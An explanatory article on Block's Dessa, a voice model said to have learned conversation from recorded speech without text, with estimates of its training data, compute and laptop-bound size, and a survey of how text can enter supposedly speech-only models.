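# How Block's Dessa learned conversation from recorded speech alone

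## What Block announced and how voice models usually work

Dessa is an artificial-intelligence model that holds spoken conversations. Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App, presented it on 23 October 2026 as a research preview. Most voice assistants get much of their ability from a model trained on an enormous quantity of text. Block says Dessa learned to talk from recordings of human conversation, with no written words and no parts taken from an existing model.

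Children learn to hold a conversation before they can read, but getting machines to do so without text has been much harder. Research on speech-only models, which learn from and produce sound with no written words in their training signal, has mostly yielded models with small vocabularies and rambling speech. Block's announcement bears on the old question of how much language, fluency and factual knowledge a model can pick up from sound alone.

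A small research lab inside Block built the model. Former members of Dessa, a Toronto deep-learning startup, founded the lab, and the model shares the startup's name. Ragavan Thurairatnam leads the lab, which reports directly to Jack Dorsey, Block's cofounder and chairman. The project page, Block's *Dessa*, lists six other researchers, three current interns and two former ones, and says the group has more than eight years of experience with generated speech. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, recalls that in 2019 the startup made a fake version of the podcaster Joe Rogan's voice and then withheld the model, warning that such technology could help someone impersonate a politician.

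Some of Block's claims about Dessa are easier for outsiders to check than others. Block says Dessa is full-duplex, meaning that it listens and speaks at the same time. It also says Dessa laughs in mid-sentence, interrupts, and gives backchannels, the short signs of attention such as "yeah" that people offer while somebody else is talking. The model is said to run on a MacBook Pro M4 Max or better. A listener can judge the conversational behaviour from a recording, but not the claims about training, because fluent speech sounds the same whether or not text played a part in producing it.

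Block's boldest statement combines the two kinds of claim. Block says that, as far as it knows, Dessa is the first AI trained only on human speech that a person can have a realistic live conversation with. This is narrower than claiming to have built the first speech-only model, and it depends heavily on what counts as "realistic".

The public evidence consists of clips, six on Block's page and others that Thurairatnam has posted on X. Five of the six on Block's page are live recordings of a person talking to Dessa, and in the sixth Dessa talks to OpenAI's GPT-Live-1. Block says that it added the subtitles afterwards and that nobody steered the model. It does not say how many conversations it recorded to get these clips, so they show that Dessa can behave this way but not how often it does. If one conversation in twenty went well, a team would need about 120 recordings to get six good ones,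 which is a few days' work.

Block is giving a small group of AI safety researchers early access to the model to look for risks the team has not anticipated, and it invites others in the field to write in. Everyone else has only the recordings. On the page, Block names the hardware it used for training and makes a rough comparison of word counts, but it does not give the model's architecture or size, the hours of audio used, or any test results.

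### Learning by predicting the next item

To see why anyone would doubt or admire the training claim, it helps to know how a language model learns.

A language model takes a sequence of items and assigns a probability to every item that could come next. In a text model the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "I didn't say she stole my", a model might assign 0.2 to "heart", 0.05 to "code" and almost nothing to "the" (the figures are invented for illustration). During training, the program compares these probabilities with the token that really came next, and computes a penalty:

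penalty = −log₂(probability given to the true next token)

If the true word was "code", the penalty is about 4.3 bits. Had the model given "code" a probability of one half, it would have been 1 bit. The program then nudges the model's internal numbers, its weights, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and moves on. Over a text of T tokens the quantity to reduce is the average:

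loss = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Raising 2 to the power of this average gives the perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a sequence. A loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, meaning that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among eight tokens. Researchers call this training self-supervised learning because the correct answers are already in the data and nobody has to label them. To produce language, the model draws a token from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats.

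This simple exercise can teach a model grammar and facts. A model that has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" does better if it has learned that "are" follows more often than "is", and a model that has to continue "The capital of Australia is" does better if its weights encode the word "Canberra". Grammar and facts lower the penalty only as far as they appear in the data, so it matters a lot whether the data are encyclopaedias or people chatting. Developers call this first long stage pretraining. A later stage, post-training, shapes the model's behaviour, for instance so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions like it.

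A recording is a long series of air pressure measurements, with no spelling and no gaps between words, so it isn't already divided into tokens. Developers usually cut the audio into short slices and replace each slice with the nearest entry in a learned inventory of sounds. Each entry is called a speech unit, and a model can predict the next speech unit just as a text model predicts the next token. Block has not disclosed whether Dessa works this way.

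### One sentence through three designs

Block's page has a useful test sentence, "I didn't say she stole my CUDA code" (CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its chips). A speaker can stress any of the seven words other than "CUDA".

| Stressed word | What a listener gathers |
|---|---|
| **I** | Somebody else said it |
| **didn't** | A flat denial |
| **say** | The speaker may have hinted it |
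| **she** | Another person took the code |
| **stole** | She got it some other way, perhaps by borrowing |
| **my** | The code was someone else's |
| **code** | She took something, though not the code |

Stress belongs to prosody, the pitch, rhythm, loudness and emphasis of speech. The three ways of building a voice assistant treat it very differently.

The oldest of them is the cascade, a chain of separate models. The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade in which one model transcribed the user's speech, a large language model wrote a response, and a third model read the response aloud, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains. The recogniser writes down the same seven words whether the user stresses "she" or "stole". The language model therefore receives identical input and has the same chance of giving any particular reply, although a person would ask "Who did, then?" if the stress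 fell on "she" and "So she had permission?" if it fell on "stole".

If all seven readings are equally likely, the stress carries log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits of information. A plain transcript preserves none of them, and no later stage can restore them. A better language model in the middle of a cascade can only guess better from context. That is often enough. For example, if the user has just named another suspect, the text alone suggests that the stress falls on "she". But context doesn't help when tone is the only clue, as it tends to be with sarcasm or distress. The same problem recurs at the end of the cascade, where the speech synthesiser has to choose an intonation because the text model's output doesn't specify one.

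Cascades are also slow, because each model waits for the one before it. But they let the developer use a strong text model, with everything it has learned, and they produce a written record of both sides of the conversation.

A speech-text model takes in sound directly, without a recogniser, so the seven readings enter as seven different sequences of speech units and the stress can affect the reply. But the model has also learned from text, or writes text alongside its speech. Developers often build one by training a finished text model further on audio. SpeechGPT began as Meta's LLaMA, and USDM as a model from the French company Mistral. Starting this way helps because the text model has already learned grammar and many facts.

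The model may miss the stress if its speech units are too coarse to record it, or if it has met too few examples in which stress changed the outcome, since writing seldom marks it. *PersonaPlex* (2026) shows how much a speech model can depend on text. It describes a full-duplex model that takes its role from a written prompt and its voice from a speech sample. Its developers trained it on a large set of synthetic conversations, which text models wrote and speech synthesisers spoke. In such conversations, "my" is stressed only where a synthesiser happened to stress it.

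A speech-only model uses no text at any point. It receives the test sentence as sound and continues it with more sound. Its training data have no labels for words or stress, but tracking stress still improves its predictions, because in recorded conversation the reply to "I didn't say *she* stole my code" tends to differ from the reply to the same words with "stole" stressed. The model retains the 2.8 bits of information about stress if its speech units preserve them and the data contain enough cases to learn from.

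A speech-only model has to learn that recordings of the same sentence have something in common, even when the voices, speeds and background noise differ. A text model avoids this problem because it receives the same string every time. Block describes a similar difficulty, saying that even one person repeating a sentence in the same way produces different data, and that a spoken word takes up thousands of times more bytes than a typed one. A speech-only model also misses information that people write down but rarely say. Block is therefore claiming that its model can hold a competent conversation despite being trained without text, the largest known source of linguistic and factual knowledge.

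### GPT-Live and Gemini Live

Duplex operation, in which a model listens while it talks, is separate from the role of text, though the publicity for Dessa tends to conflate the two. A speech-text model can be duplex or take strict turns, and OpenAI has sold both kinds.

OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode processed and generated audio within a single model, but waited for the user to finish before responding. A small program called the turn detector decided when the user had finished. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that guessing too early cuts the user off, while guessing too late makes the assistant sluggish. Because the detector relied on silence, it could mistake a pause to think for the end of a turn.

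GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026, works without the detector. Audio flows continuously into and out of the voice model, and many times a second the model decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. It also says "mhmm". OpenAI reports that in its own test, people strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode, the company's older product, in matched conversations of five to ten minutes.

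GPT-Live relies on a second model for knowledge. When a question calls for a web search or longer reasoning, the voice model passes it to one of OpenAI's frontier models, at launch GPT-5.5, and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. Uberti and Malkani explain that, to shorten the wait, the server opens a session with the frontier model as soon as the call begins and loads it with the conversation so far, before anyone has asked a hard question. They concede that the voice model can cover for a slow answer only briefly. The server also builds partial text transcripts during the call to work out whose turn it is to speak and to supply the chat display, the analytics and some of the safety systems.

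OpenAI reports that GPT-Live made large gains over Advanced Voice Mode on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions. But the GPT-Live versions in that comparison had GPT-5.5 models working in the background, so the scores measure the combined system. In its announcement, OpenAI does not report how much the voice model could answer alone or describe the voice model's training data.

Google's nearest counterpart dates from 15 September 2026. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) presents the two models as the company's most advanced yet for live dialogue. The headline *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* (Wheatley, 2026) suggests that Google, like OpenAI, wants to combine quick talk with slower thought. These models may or may not listen while they speak, since "live dialogue" does not necessarily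 mean full-duplex.

The best guide to how Gemini 3.8 Live uses text is an earlier model in the same line, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Google DeepMind (2026) states in its March 2026 model card that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live builds on Gemini 3 Pro, a general model that handles several media. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live accepts audio, images, video and text, and returns audio and text. It is therefore a speech-text model that combines the knowledge and the voice in one system, where OpenAI uses two. Gemini 3.8 Live very probably works the same way, though we can't confirm this from an earlier model's card.

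Some of Block's framing looks dated next to these products. Block complains that current voice AI turns the user's voice into text and throws the rest away. That describes a cascade fairly but is a poor description of GPT-Live, which had been on the market for three months and which Block used as the conversation partner in one of its own clips. The News International's *Jack Dorsey’s Block launches Dessa AI voice model, but users aren’t happy* (2026) repeated the point, saying that ChatGPT and Gemini convert speech to text before replying. By October 2026, commercial products could already listen while speaking and take in sound directly. If Block's account is right, Dessa differs from them because it has no text in its training and no text model to draw on, so any fact it offers must come from its own weights and have been learned through sound.

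### First reactions

Reporters agreed about the voice but were less sure about the conversation. The Verge found some of the chats awkward and uncanny. Caffier (2026), in *Check Out the Many Uncanny, Human-ish Voices From Block's New AI Model*, thought Dessa made ChatGPT sound robotic in a side-by-side video, but noticed that in a guessing game with a Block intern, it kept guessing after she said it had won. In another video, the model spoke with what Caffier heard as the cadence of an African American man, and talked about a tiring job picking produce and a newborn son. Caffier hinted that the replies to that post were unkind. A mistake like the one in the guessing game is stronger evidence than the praise because it appeared in material Block itself selected.

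Users on X were divided, according to the same News International report. A second article from the outlet, *Block's Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* (2026), pointed out that every demonstration so far had come from Block. It also wrongly stated that Dessa learned from "thousands of times fewer words" than language models do, while Block's figure is hundreds of times fewer.

The sharpest criticism concerned fraud. Croucher argues that a robotic voice used to work as a safety feature, because people knew at once that they weren't hearing a person. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, and contacted five officials, three of them foreign ministers. The impostor left recorded messages, but Croucher expects a future one to hold a live conversation. The FBI advises people to listen for odd tone and word choice, but a model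 like Dessa gets both right. Croucher has more faith in the FBI's other suggestion, that families agree on a secret word.

A swindler gains nothing from Dessa having been trained without text, and Block does not claim that the model can copy a chosen person's voice. It matters more that Dessa runs on a laptop, because a company has far less control over a model on somebody else's computer. OpenAI runs GPT-Live on its own servers, where it can steer or end a conversation while the model is speaking. It also restricts GPT-Live to a set of predefined voices and, since 31 July 2026, has added a watermark that its verification tool can detect. Block's announcement mentions no watermark, and for now the main safeguard is that few people have the model.

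Coverage seems to have stopped within days. General news and web searches on 6 December 2026 returned nothing about Dessa dated after 26 October, so they showed no later technical report, independent test or public release. Such broad searches could miss a paper on a preprint server.

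## What Block's published facts imply about data, computing power and size

Block has given few numbers for Dessa, and its two figures about data are ratios that leave out one of the two quantities being compared. Together with published figures for text models and hardware, these numbers still give a rough idea of how much speech Dessa learned from, how long the training took and how large the model can be.

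Block makes these technical statements:

| Subject | What Block says | What Block leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Human conversation only, with hundreds of times fewer words than large language models need | Hours, languages, the source of the recordings, the speakers' consent |
| Size of the raw data | A spoken word takes thousands of times more bytes than a typed one | The audio quality, and how the model divides up the sound |
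| Design | Audio in, audio out, full-duplex, no pretrained models | The architecture and the number of parameters |
| Training hardware | One NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | Training time, and the computing spent on earlier experiments |
| Speed in use | Faster than real time | The delay before a reply, and the machine on which Block measured it |
| Hardware in use | A MacBook Pro M4 Max or better | The memory needed, and whether the laptop runs a reduced version |
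| Quality | Selected clips | Any test score |

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, also called weights. SmartArena's *Block ukázal hlasovú AI Dessa trénovanú bez textu* (2026), a Slovak news article, adds quality control of the recordings to the list of gaps. It also points out that the hardware and speed figures are Block's own, and that Block gives no method for comparing them with those of other voice systems.

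For the people in the recordings, the most important missing information is about consent. The privacy notice on Block's page covers visitors to the website, not the voices in the training data.

The estimates below are rough calculations, not Block's own figures. They are based on Block's statements, public specifications and a few assumptions, and some of those assumptions could easily be off several-fold.

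### Hours of speech

Block doesn't name the text model behind its comparison, so turning "hundreds of times fewer words" into a quantity requires choosing one. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which can be the low case. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion, which can be the high case. "Hundreds" could mean anything from 100 to 900.

The remaining conversions come from Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, who work with two rules of thumb: four text tokens make about three words, and people in conversation say about three words a second. That is 10,800 words an hour, so:

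hours = (text tokens × 3/4) ÷ (reduction factor × 10,800)

In the lowest case, 15 trillion tokens are 11.25 trillion words. Dividing by 900 leaves 12.5 billion words, which take about 1.2 million hours to say. In the highest case, 36 trillion tokens are 27 trillion words. Dividing by 100 leaves 270 billion words, which take 25 million hours to say.

| Reduction factor | Compared with 15 trillion tokens | Compared with 36 trillion tokens |
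|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.4 million hours | 25 million hours |
| 300 | 3.5 million hours | 8.3 million hours |
| 900 | 1.2 million hours | 2.8 million hours |

This is a wide range, but even at the lowest estimate, the recordings would take over 130 years to play without a break. Block likes to compare Dessa to a baby that learns by listening. A four-year-old who has been awake for twelve hours a day has had about 17,500 waking hours, and the lowest estimate is more than sixty times that.

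Dessa's estimated word count is small for a text model only by recent standards. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens, or 225 billion words, which is within the estimated range for Dessa. Block's "hundreds of times fewer" therefore may not mean that Dessa learns language more efficiently than a text model. Block partly concedes this, joking that text models also have to learn programming languages such as C++. A fair test would train a text model on the same number of words and ask both models the same questions. Block has not published such a test.

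A company can gather this much speech. In a study at Apple, Ramapuram and colleagues filtered a larger collection from publicly accessible sources down to 7 million hours of English conversation. Commissioning it would be much harder. At $20 an hour for each of two speakers, 1.2 million hours of conversation would cost about $48 million in wages, and 10 million hours would cost $400 million. A lab that describes itself as very small probably didn't pay for that, so most of the recordings were probably made for some purpose other than training a voice model. If so, it matters what the speakers had agreed to.

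The estimate depends most on the choice of text model. If Block meant a corpus like GPT-3's, the same arithmetic gives only 23,000 to 210,000 hours. The reduction factor matters nearly as much. With the mistaken "thousands" from The News International, every figure in the table would be about ten times smaller. Block's page uses the phrase "thousands of times" about bytes, which may explain the mistake. Long silences in the recordings would increase the hours, because the same number of words would take longer. Block may also have counted each word in its collection once, or counted all the words the model processed, which is a larger number if training went through the recordings more than once.

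### Bytes per word

Block's figure for bytes is easier to check. Ramapuram and colleagues use audio with 24,000 measurements a second. If each measurement takes 2 bytes, a common choice, a second of sound takes 48,000 bytes. At three words a second, that is 16,000 bytes per word. A typed English word averages about five letters and a space, or 6 bytes. A spoken word therefore takes about 2,700 times as many bytes as a typed one, so Block's "thousands" is right.

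The statement would be true of almost any decent uncompressed recording, so we can learn almost nothing about Dessa from it. At CD quality, with 44,100 measurements a second on one channel, the ratio is about 4,900, and at 16,000 measurements a second it is about 1,800. It falls into the hundreds only for something like an old telephone line, with 8,000 one-byte measurements a second.

If Dessa was trained on between 100 and 900 times fewer words than a text model, and each word took 2,700 times more bytes as audio than as text, then its raw training data were some 3 to 27 times larger than the text model's. Ten million hours of audio at this quality come to about 1.7 million gigabytes.

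Most of those extra bytes record the speaker's voice, the room, the microphone and the traffic outside rather than words. They also record the prosody that Block wants the model to detect. Training a model to predict every measurement would use nearly all the computing on such detail. If the developer cuts the sound into slices first, the computing needed for training depends on the number of slices rather than the number of bytes.

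### Training on one rack

The GB200 NVL72 is a liquid-cooled cabinet of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell graphics processors, connected so closely that they act as a single very large one. NVIDIA lists its speed as 360 petaflops (360 million billion operations a second) in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training.

The system reaches 360 petaflops only when many of the weights are zero in a regular pattern, which lets the chips skip them. Ordinary training doesn't use this shortcut, so only half of that figure applies to it. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* gives 2,500 trillion operations a second for each processor without the shortcut, or 180 petaflops for all 72. The specification sheet *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists both values.

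Actual throughput would be below even 180 petaflops, because processors spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. It is reasonable to assume they achieve 40% of that figure, which is close to what Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model. That gives 72 petaflops, or 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

The standard formula for the work involved, which Ramapuram and colleagues also use, is:

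C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of positions the model processes in training. A position is a token in a text model and a slice of sound in a speech model. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter at each position. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a sum, which takes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more.

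D depends on the frame rate, the number of slices per second. Developers have used very different rates. Take 12.5 as a low one, and 80, the rate in Ramapuram and colleagues' model, as a high one. Ten million hours are 3.6 × 10¹⁰ seconds, which gives 4.5 × 10¹¹ positions at the low rate and 2.9 × 10¹² at the high rate. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a common size for one that runs on a good laptop:

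at 12.5 slices a second: C = 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.9 × 10²² operations, or about 3 days

at 80 slices a second: C = 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.9 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ operations, or about 20 days

The time grows in proportion to the hours of speech:

| Hours of speech | 12.5 slices a second | 80 slices a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 9 hours | 2.3 days |
| 10 million | 3 days | 19 days |
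| 25 million | 8 days | 49 days |

Block's claim about the rack is therefore believable without assuming any special trick. One rack is little computing power by the standards of text models. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and training it on 15 trillion tokens would take the same rack about sixteen years. Most of that gap comes from the size of the model and the number of tokens, so using "only one" rack is weak evidence that Block's team found an unusually efficient method.

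The rack doesn't tightly limit Dessa's size either. In 90 days it could train a model of about 200 billion parameters on ten million hours at the low frame rate, or one of about 32 billion at the high rate. Its memory would be sufficient for both. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so the processors' combined 13.4 terabytes could hold some 800 billion parameters, before allowing for working space.

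Several things could change these figures. An 8-bit number format would double the rack's speed, halving the training times. A second pass through the recordings would double the training times. If Dessa keeps separate streams for the two speakers and processes each in full, as a full-duplex model might, the number of positions also doubles. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters at each position, N should count only those in use, so the whole model could be much larger for the same amount of computation.

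The formula also leaves out attention, the operation by which most language models compare each position with the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the recording gets longer. For a typical 7-billion-parameter design, with 32 layers that each handle 4,096 numbers per position, training on ten-minute stretches would add about 14% to the total computation at 12.5 slices a second. At 80 slices a second it would add about 90%, and the 20 days would become more than five weeks.

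Block says only that it trained Dessa on one rack. It doesn't say how many failed or smaller runs came first, or what machines they used. The team has worked on generated speech for over eight years, so those earlier runs could easily have used more computing power in total than the final one.

### What fits on a laptop

The laptop gives a tighter limit. To produce each new slice of sound, the computer has to fetch from memory every weight it uses, and on a laptop with one user the fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic. So the speed of the memory, its bandwidth, limits how much model the computer can run through at each step:

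gigabytes of weights per step ≤ bandwidth ÷ steps per second

A full-duplex model has to process what it hears even while it is silent, so its silences don't free up computing time. If it takes one step per slice, it must run 12.5 or 80 steps every second for the whole conversation.

The M4 Max comes in two versions, with a bandwidth of 410 or 546 gigabytes a second, according to Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications*. Block doesn't say which one it means, so the slower is the safer choice. It allows 32.8 gigabytes of weights per step at 12.5 steps a second, and 5.1 gigabytes at 80. The number of parameters this buys depends on how many bits the developer spends on each, since people often round the weights off to make a model fit on a small machine:

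| Bits per parameter | 12.5 steps a second | 80 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 billion | 2.6 billion |
| 8 | 33 billion | 5.1 billion |
| 4 | 66 billion | 10 billion |

The faster version raises all of these by a third. The 7-billion-parameter model from the training estimate would run comfortably at the low frame rate, even at 16 bits. At the high rate it would need 4 bits, because 8 bits would require reading 560 gigabytes a second, slightly more than the faster M4 Max can supply.

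The largest figures in the table are optimistic. The slower M4 Max comes with 36 gigabytes of memory, which must also hold the operating system, so a model of 32.8 gigabytes would barely fit, if at all. Real programs also fall short of the listed bandwidth, and the computer has to read back its stored record of the conversation at each step. For the 7-billion-parameter design described above, without memory-saving measures, that record would reach about 4 gigabytes after ten minutes at 12.5 slices a second and about 25 gigabytes at 80. Developers can shrink the record several times over, and Block would have needed to do so at the higher rate.

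Block's choice of laptop might also hint at a *minimum* size. Apple sells the same MacBook Pro with a cheaper chip, the M4 Pro, whose bandwidth is 273 gigabytes a second. If Dessa runs on the M4 Max but is too slow on the M4 Pro, and bandwidth is the reason, then each step reads between 22 and 33 gigabytes at the low frame rate, or between 3.4 and 5.1 at the high rate. This is guesswork, because the M4 Max also has more graphics cores, and Block's researchers may just have listed the laptops they had. The words "or better" add little, since the model has to run on the M4 Max anyway. The newer M5 Max also has only about 12% more bandwidth, at 460 or 614 gigabytes a second in Apple's *MacBook Pro (16-inch, M5 Pro or M5 Max)*.

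Some designs can exceed the limit. A mixture-of-experts model reads only part of its weights at each step, so its full size could approach the laptop's total memory, up to 128 gigabytes on the most expensive M4 Max. A model that produces several slices in one step needs fewer steps per second and can also be larger, but it reacts more slowly. A model that needs several passes for each slice has to be smaller.

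Block says that Dessa runs faster than real time and that it runs on the laptop, but doesn't say that it reaches that speed there. A live conversation on the laptop would still have to keep up with the speaker, so the limit holds for whatever version Block has running on a MacBook. Block doesn't say what machine produced the clips, though. If it was a server, they could come from a larger model than any laptop can run.

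## Where text can enter a model said to be trained without it

Block sums up Dessa's training as "No text, no pretrained models". A model can satisfy either of these claims without the other. Researchers use words like "textless" and "speech-only" loosely. *Align-SLM* (2024), for example, has "textless" in its subtitle, but it describes a further-trained version of TWIST, whose developers started from a text model. In this field, "textless" usually means that the model doesn't predict text while it learns from speech, though its weights may have been trained on text before that.

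Text can reach a voice model by several routes, and some carry far more language than others.

### Transcripts as training targets

The most text can enter when the model is given the written words and trained to predict them along with the sound. Transcripts of the 7 million hours in Apple's collection would contain about 76 billion words, or about 450 gigabytes of text. With them, the model would not have to learn from sound alone which stretches of sound are the same word.

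Some speech models train on sequences that alternate between speech and text. Others generate a stream of text, called an inner monologue, as they speak. Moshi, a full-duplex model from the Paris lab Kyutai, generates the text of each word slightly before the audio.

Chou, Zhou and Livescu compared these arrangements in models of the same size in *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026). They transcribed each model's speech and measured the transcripts' perplexity with a text model. The version without text scored 151.7, the switching version scored 164.1, and a version that wrote each word before speaking it scored 58.9. Real recordings scored 43.8. Text helped only when the model could use it to plan its next word, although the switching version also got about half as much speech per training step.

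Chou and colleagues then added a teacher, an already trained text model whose predictions the voice model learned to imitate. The teacher gives a probability for every possible next word, whereas a transcript shows only the one that came next. With the teacher and some extra training on plain text, the score fell to 51.0.

### Weights from a text model

A developer can also take an existing text model and train it further on sound alone. In *Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models*, Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2023) called this method TWIST and measured how much starting from a text model helps.

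They took OPT, a text model from Meta, and replaced its table for turning text tokens into numbers with a table of random values for 500 speech units. Starting from OPT's other weights, they trained the whole network to predict the next speech unit. For comparison, they trained the same network from random weights, tuning the learning rate separately for each version. Both versions used the same encoder and recordings, about 150,000 hours of English from audiobooks, podcasts and other public collections.

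The main tests are simple. In the word test, the model receives a real word and a similar made-up one, and passes if it gives the real word the higher probability. The grammar test does the same with a correct and an incorrect sentence. Guessing gives 50% on both. These are the results for the version with 1.3 billion parameters, with the random start first and the text start second:

| Hours of speech | Perplexity | Word test | Grammar test |
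|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 7.49 → 7.19 | 75.4% → 78.0% | 53.0% → 53.9% |
| 15,000 | 6.40 → 6.19 | 80.8% → 82.3% | 56.0% → 56.8% |
| 150,000 | 6.20 → 5.93 | 81.9% → 82.5% | 56.5% → 57.0% |

Starting from a text model's weights gave slightly better results in every comparison. On the full data, the improvement in perplexity is equivalent to about 0.06 bits per speech unit. The recordings contain about 17 units a second after the encoder merges repeats, so the text model's weights reduced prediction loss by roughly one bit per second of speech, or a third of a bit per word.

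The saving in data was much larger. A model that started from a text model and trained on 15,000 hours of speech slightly beat one that started from random weights and trained on 150,000. Starting from text also let a smaller version, with about 350 million parameters, reach the same perplexity in a quarter of the training steps. If the tenfold ratio still held at ten million hours, Block would have needed nine million of them to make up for not starting from a text model. That estimate extrapolates far beyond 150,000 hours, and the evidence on whether the advantage fades is mixed. As the data grew, the gain on the word test shrank from 2.6 points to about half a point, but the gain in perplexity didn't shrink.

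Hassid and colleagues asked listeners to rate how natural ten-second continuations of three-second prompts sounded, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model that started from random weights averaged about 3.3, the one that started from a text model's weights 3.6, and real recordings 4.1.

It is odd that starting a speech model from OPT helps. OPT's tokens are words or pieces of words, while a speech unit covers a few hundredths of a second, and a spoken word takes between 12 and 25 of them. To test whether any network trained to predict sequences would help, Hassid and colleagues tried ImageGPT, which had learned to predict the next pixel of a picture. It did much worse than a random start, with a perplexity of 7.85 against 6.20 and a word score of 72.5% against 81.9%. Two other text models, BLOOM and Pythia, helped about as much as OPT.

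So the benefit comes from something that text and speech share and pictures lack. The most likely candidate is the structure of language. A text model's middle layers have learned to link a verb to a distant subject and to stay on topic, and they can still do this once the outer layers have learned to group sounds into something like words. The experiment doesn't prove this, because nobody examined the layers. A control model trained on music would also be a fairer comparison than one trained on pictures, because music, like speech, unfolds over time.

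Much of what a text model has learned doesn't carry over to speech. Hassid and colleagues report no major transfer of semantic knowledge. They had a speech synthesiser read out short stories, each with a sensible and a wrong ending. Their largest model, which began as Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, picked the sensible ending 55.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% for people.

### Encoders and codecs

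Before a language model can predict speech units, something has to produce them. TWIST uses HuBERT, a network that learned by filling in hidden stretches of audio, without transcripts. Other developers use a codec, a network that compresses audio into compact codes and rebuilds audio from them. Kyutai's *Neural audio codecs* explains that the lab first developed its codec, Mimi, for Moshi, and that others have since adopted it. Kyutai trained part of Mimi to imitate WavLM, a pretrained Microsoft network that had itself learned from speech without transcripts.

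Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, is a different case because it learned from recordings paired with transcripts. Ramapuram and colleagues at Apple added its encoder, with the weights frozen, to their largest model, which has 16 billion parameters. An encoder like this has learned which differences in sound change the word and which are only accent or noise, so the language model has much less to learn. The encoder should carry few facts, though, because it represents what somebody said and doesn't predict what comes next. Even with the encoder, Apple's model couldn't stay coherent for long.

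Developers can do without a pretrained encoder. In *dMel*, Apple researchers measure the strength of the sound in each of a set of frequency bands and round it to one of a few levels. This fixed formula needs no training. Ramapuram and colleagues use similar measurements, without the rounding, in their smaller models. But these models still rely on an off-the-shelf vocoder, a pretrained network that turns their output into a sound waveform.

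A model can meet either of the claims "no text" and "no pretrained models" without meeting the other. A model built on HuBERT can be free of text and still rely on a pretrained network. A developer could also avoid pretrained models by starting from random weights, but still use text by training on speech and transcripts together.

### Choosing recordings, judging replies and scoring results

Text can also affect a speech-only model through the choice of recordings it trains on. Ramapuram and colleagues used Whisper to find the English recordings in their collection, and for the smaller models kept those longer than five minutes and at least 99% English. Each yes-or-no decision about a recording carries at most one bit. The recordings average about half an hour, so 7 million hours is about 14 million recordings. Even counting the rejected ones, the filter probably passed on no more than a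 few megabytes of information, compared with 450 gigabytes for full transcripts.

A filter that adds only a few bits of information can still have a large effect on what a model learns. This one limited the model to one language instead of dozens. A developer could go further and keep only recordings whose transcripts a text model rated as informative. The speech model would then learn more facts, though it would still have to learn each one from sound.

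Text-based judges work after the first stage of training. In *Align-SLM*, a text model scores several spoken continuations, and the speech model is trained to favor the better ones. Each choice between two continuations carries at most one bit of information, so 100,000 choices carry at most about 12 kilobytes. That is far too little to teach a language, but it may be enough to keep a rambling model's speech on topic.

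Scoring a finished model with text does not change its weights. But if the developer uses the scores to pick the best of 1,000 versions, that choice can add at most 10 bits of information from the text.

### Writing read aloud

Recordings can contain written language too. More than a third of the TWIST training data came from audiobooks. Given the prompt "Can we please go swimming at the beach", the randomly initialized model continued with "Asked Tom. I should like to go swimming he said". It had learned conventions of printed fiction that people don't use in conversation, even though it had no transcripts and no inherited weights.

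Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) made one of the three training sets in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* by having a synthesiser read out about two million sentences from the web, which produced some 9,000 hours of speech. A model trained on such recordings receives only sound, but all the words in them come from written text.

### How seven projects compare

The table below adds three older models to those already discussed. With GSLM, Meta was the first to show that a language model could learn from raw speech. Google's AudioLM also keeps the speaker's voice, and Meta's dGSLM models both sides of a conversation. Apple has two rows because text enters its largest model by a different route than it enters its other models.

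| Model | Text as a target | Starting weights | Encoder or codec | Other contact with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM (2021) | No | Random | Pretrained on sound alone | Audiobooks; scoring |
| AudioLM (2022) | No | Random | Pretrained on sound alone | Audiobooks; scoring |
| dGSLM (2022) | No | Random | Pretrained on sound alone | Scoring |
| TWIST (2023) | No | Text model | Pretrained on sound alone | Audiobooks; scoring |
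| Moshi (2024) | Yes, as an inner monologue | Text model (Kyutai's Helium) | Mimi | Synthetic dialogues written by a text model |
| Apple's smaller models (2026) | No | Random | Fixed formula | Whisper chose the recordings |
| Apple's 16-billion-parameter model (2026) | No | Random | Fixed formula plus Whisper's encoder | None beyond the encoder |
| "Speech-only" model of Chou and colleagues (September 2026) | No | Text model (OpenELM-270M) | Mimi | Synthesised web text in one version; scoring |

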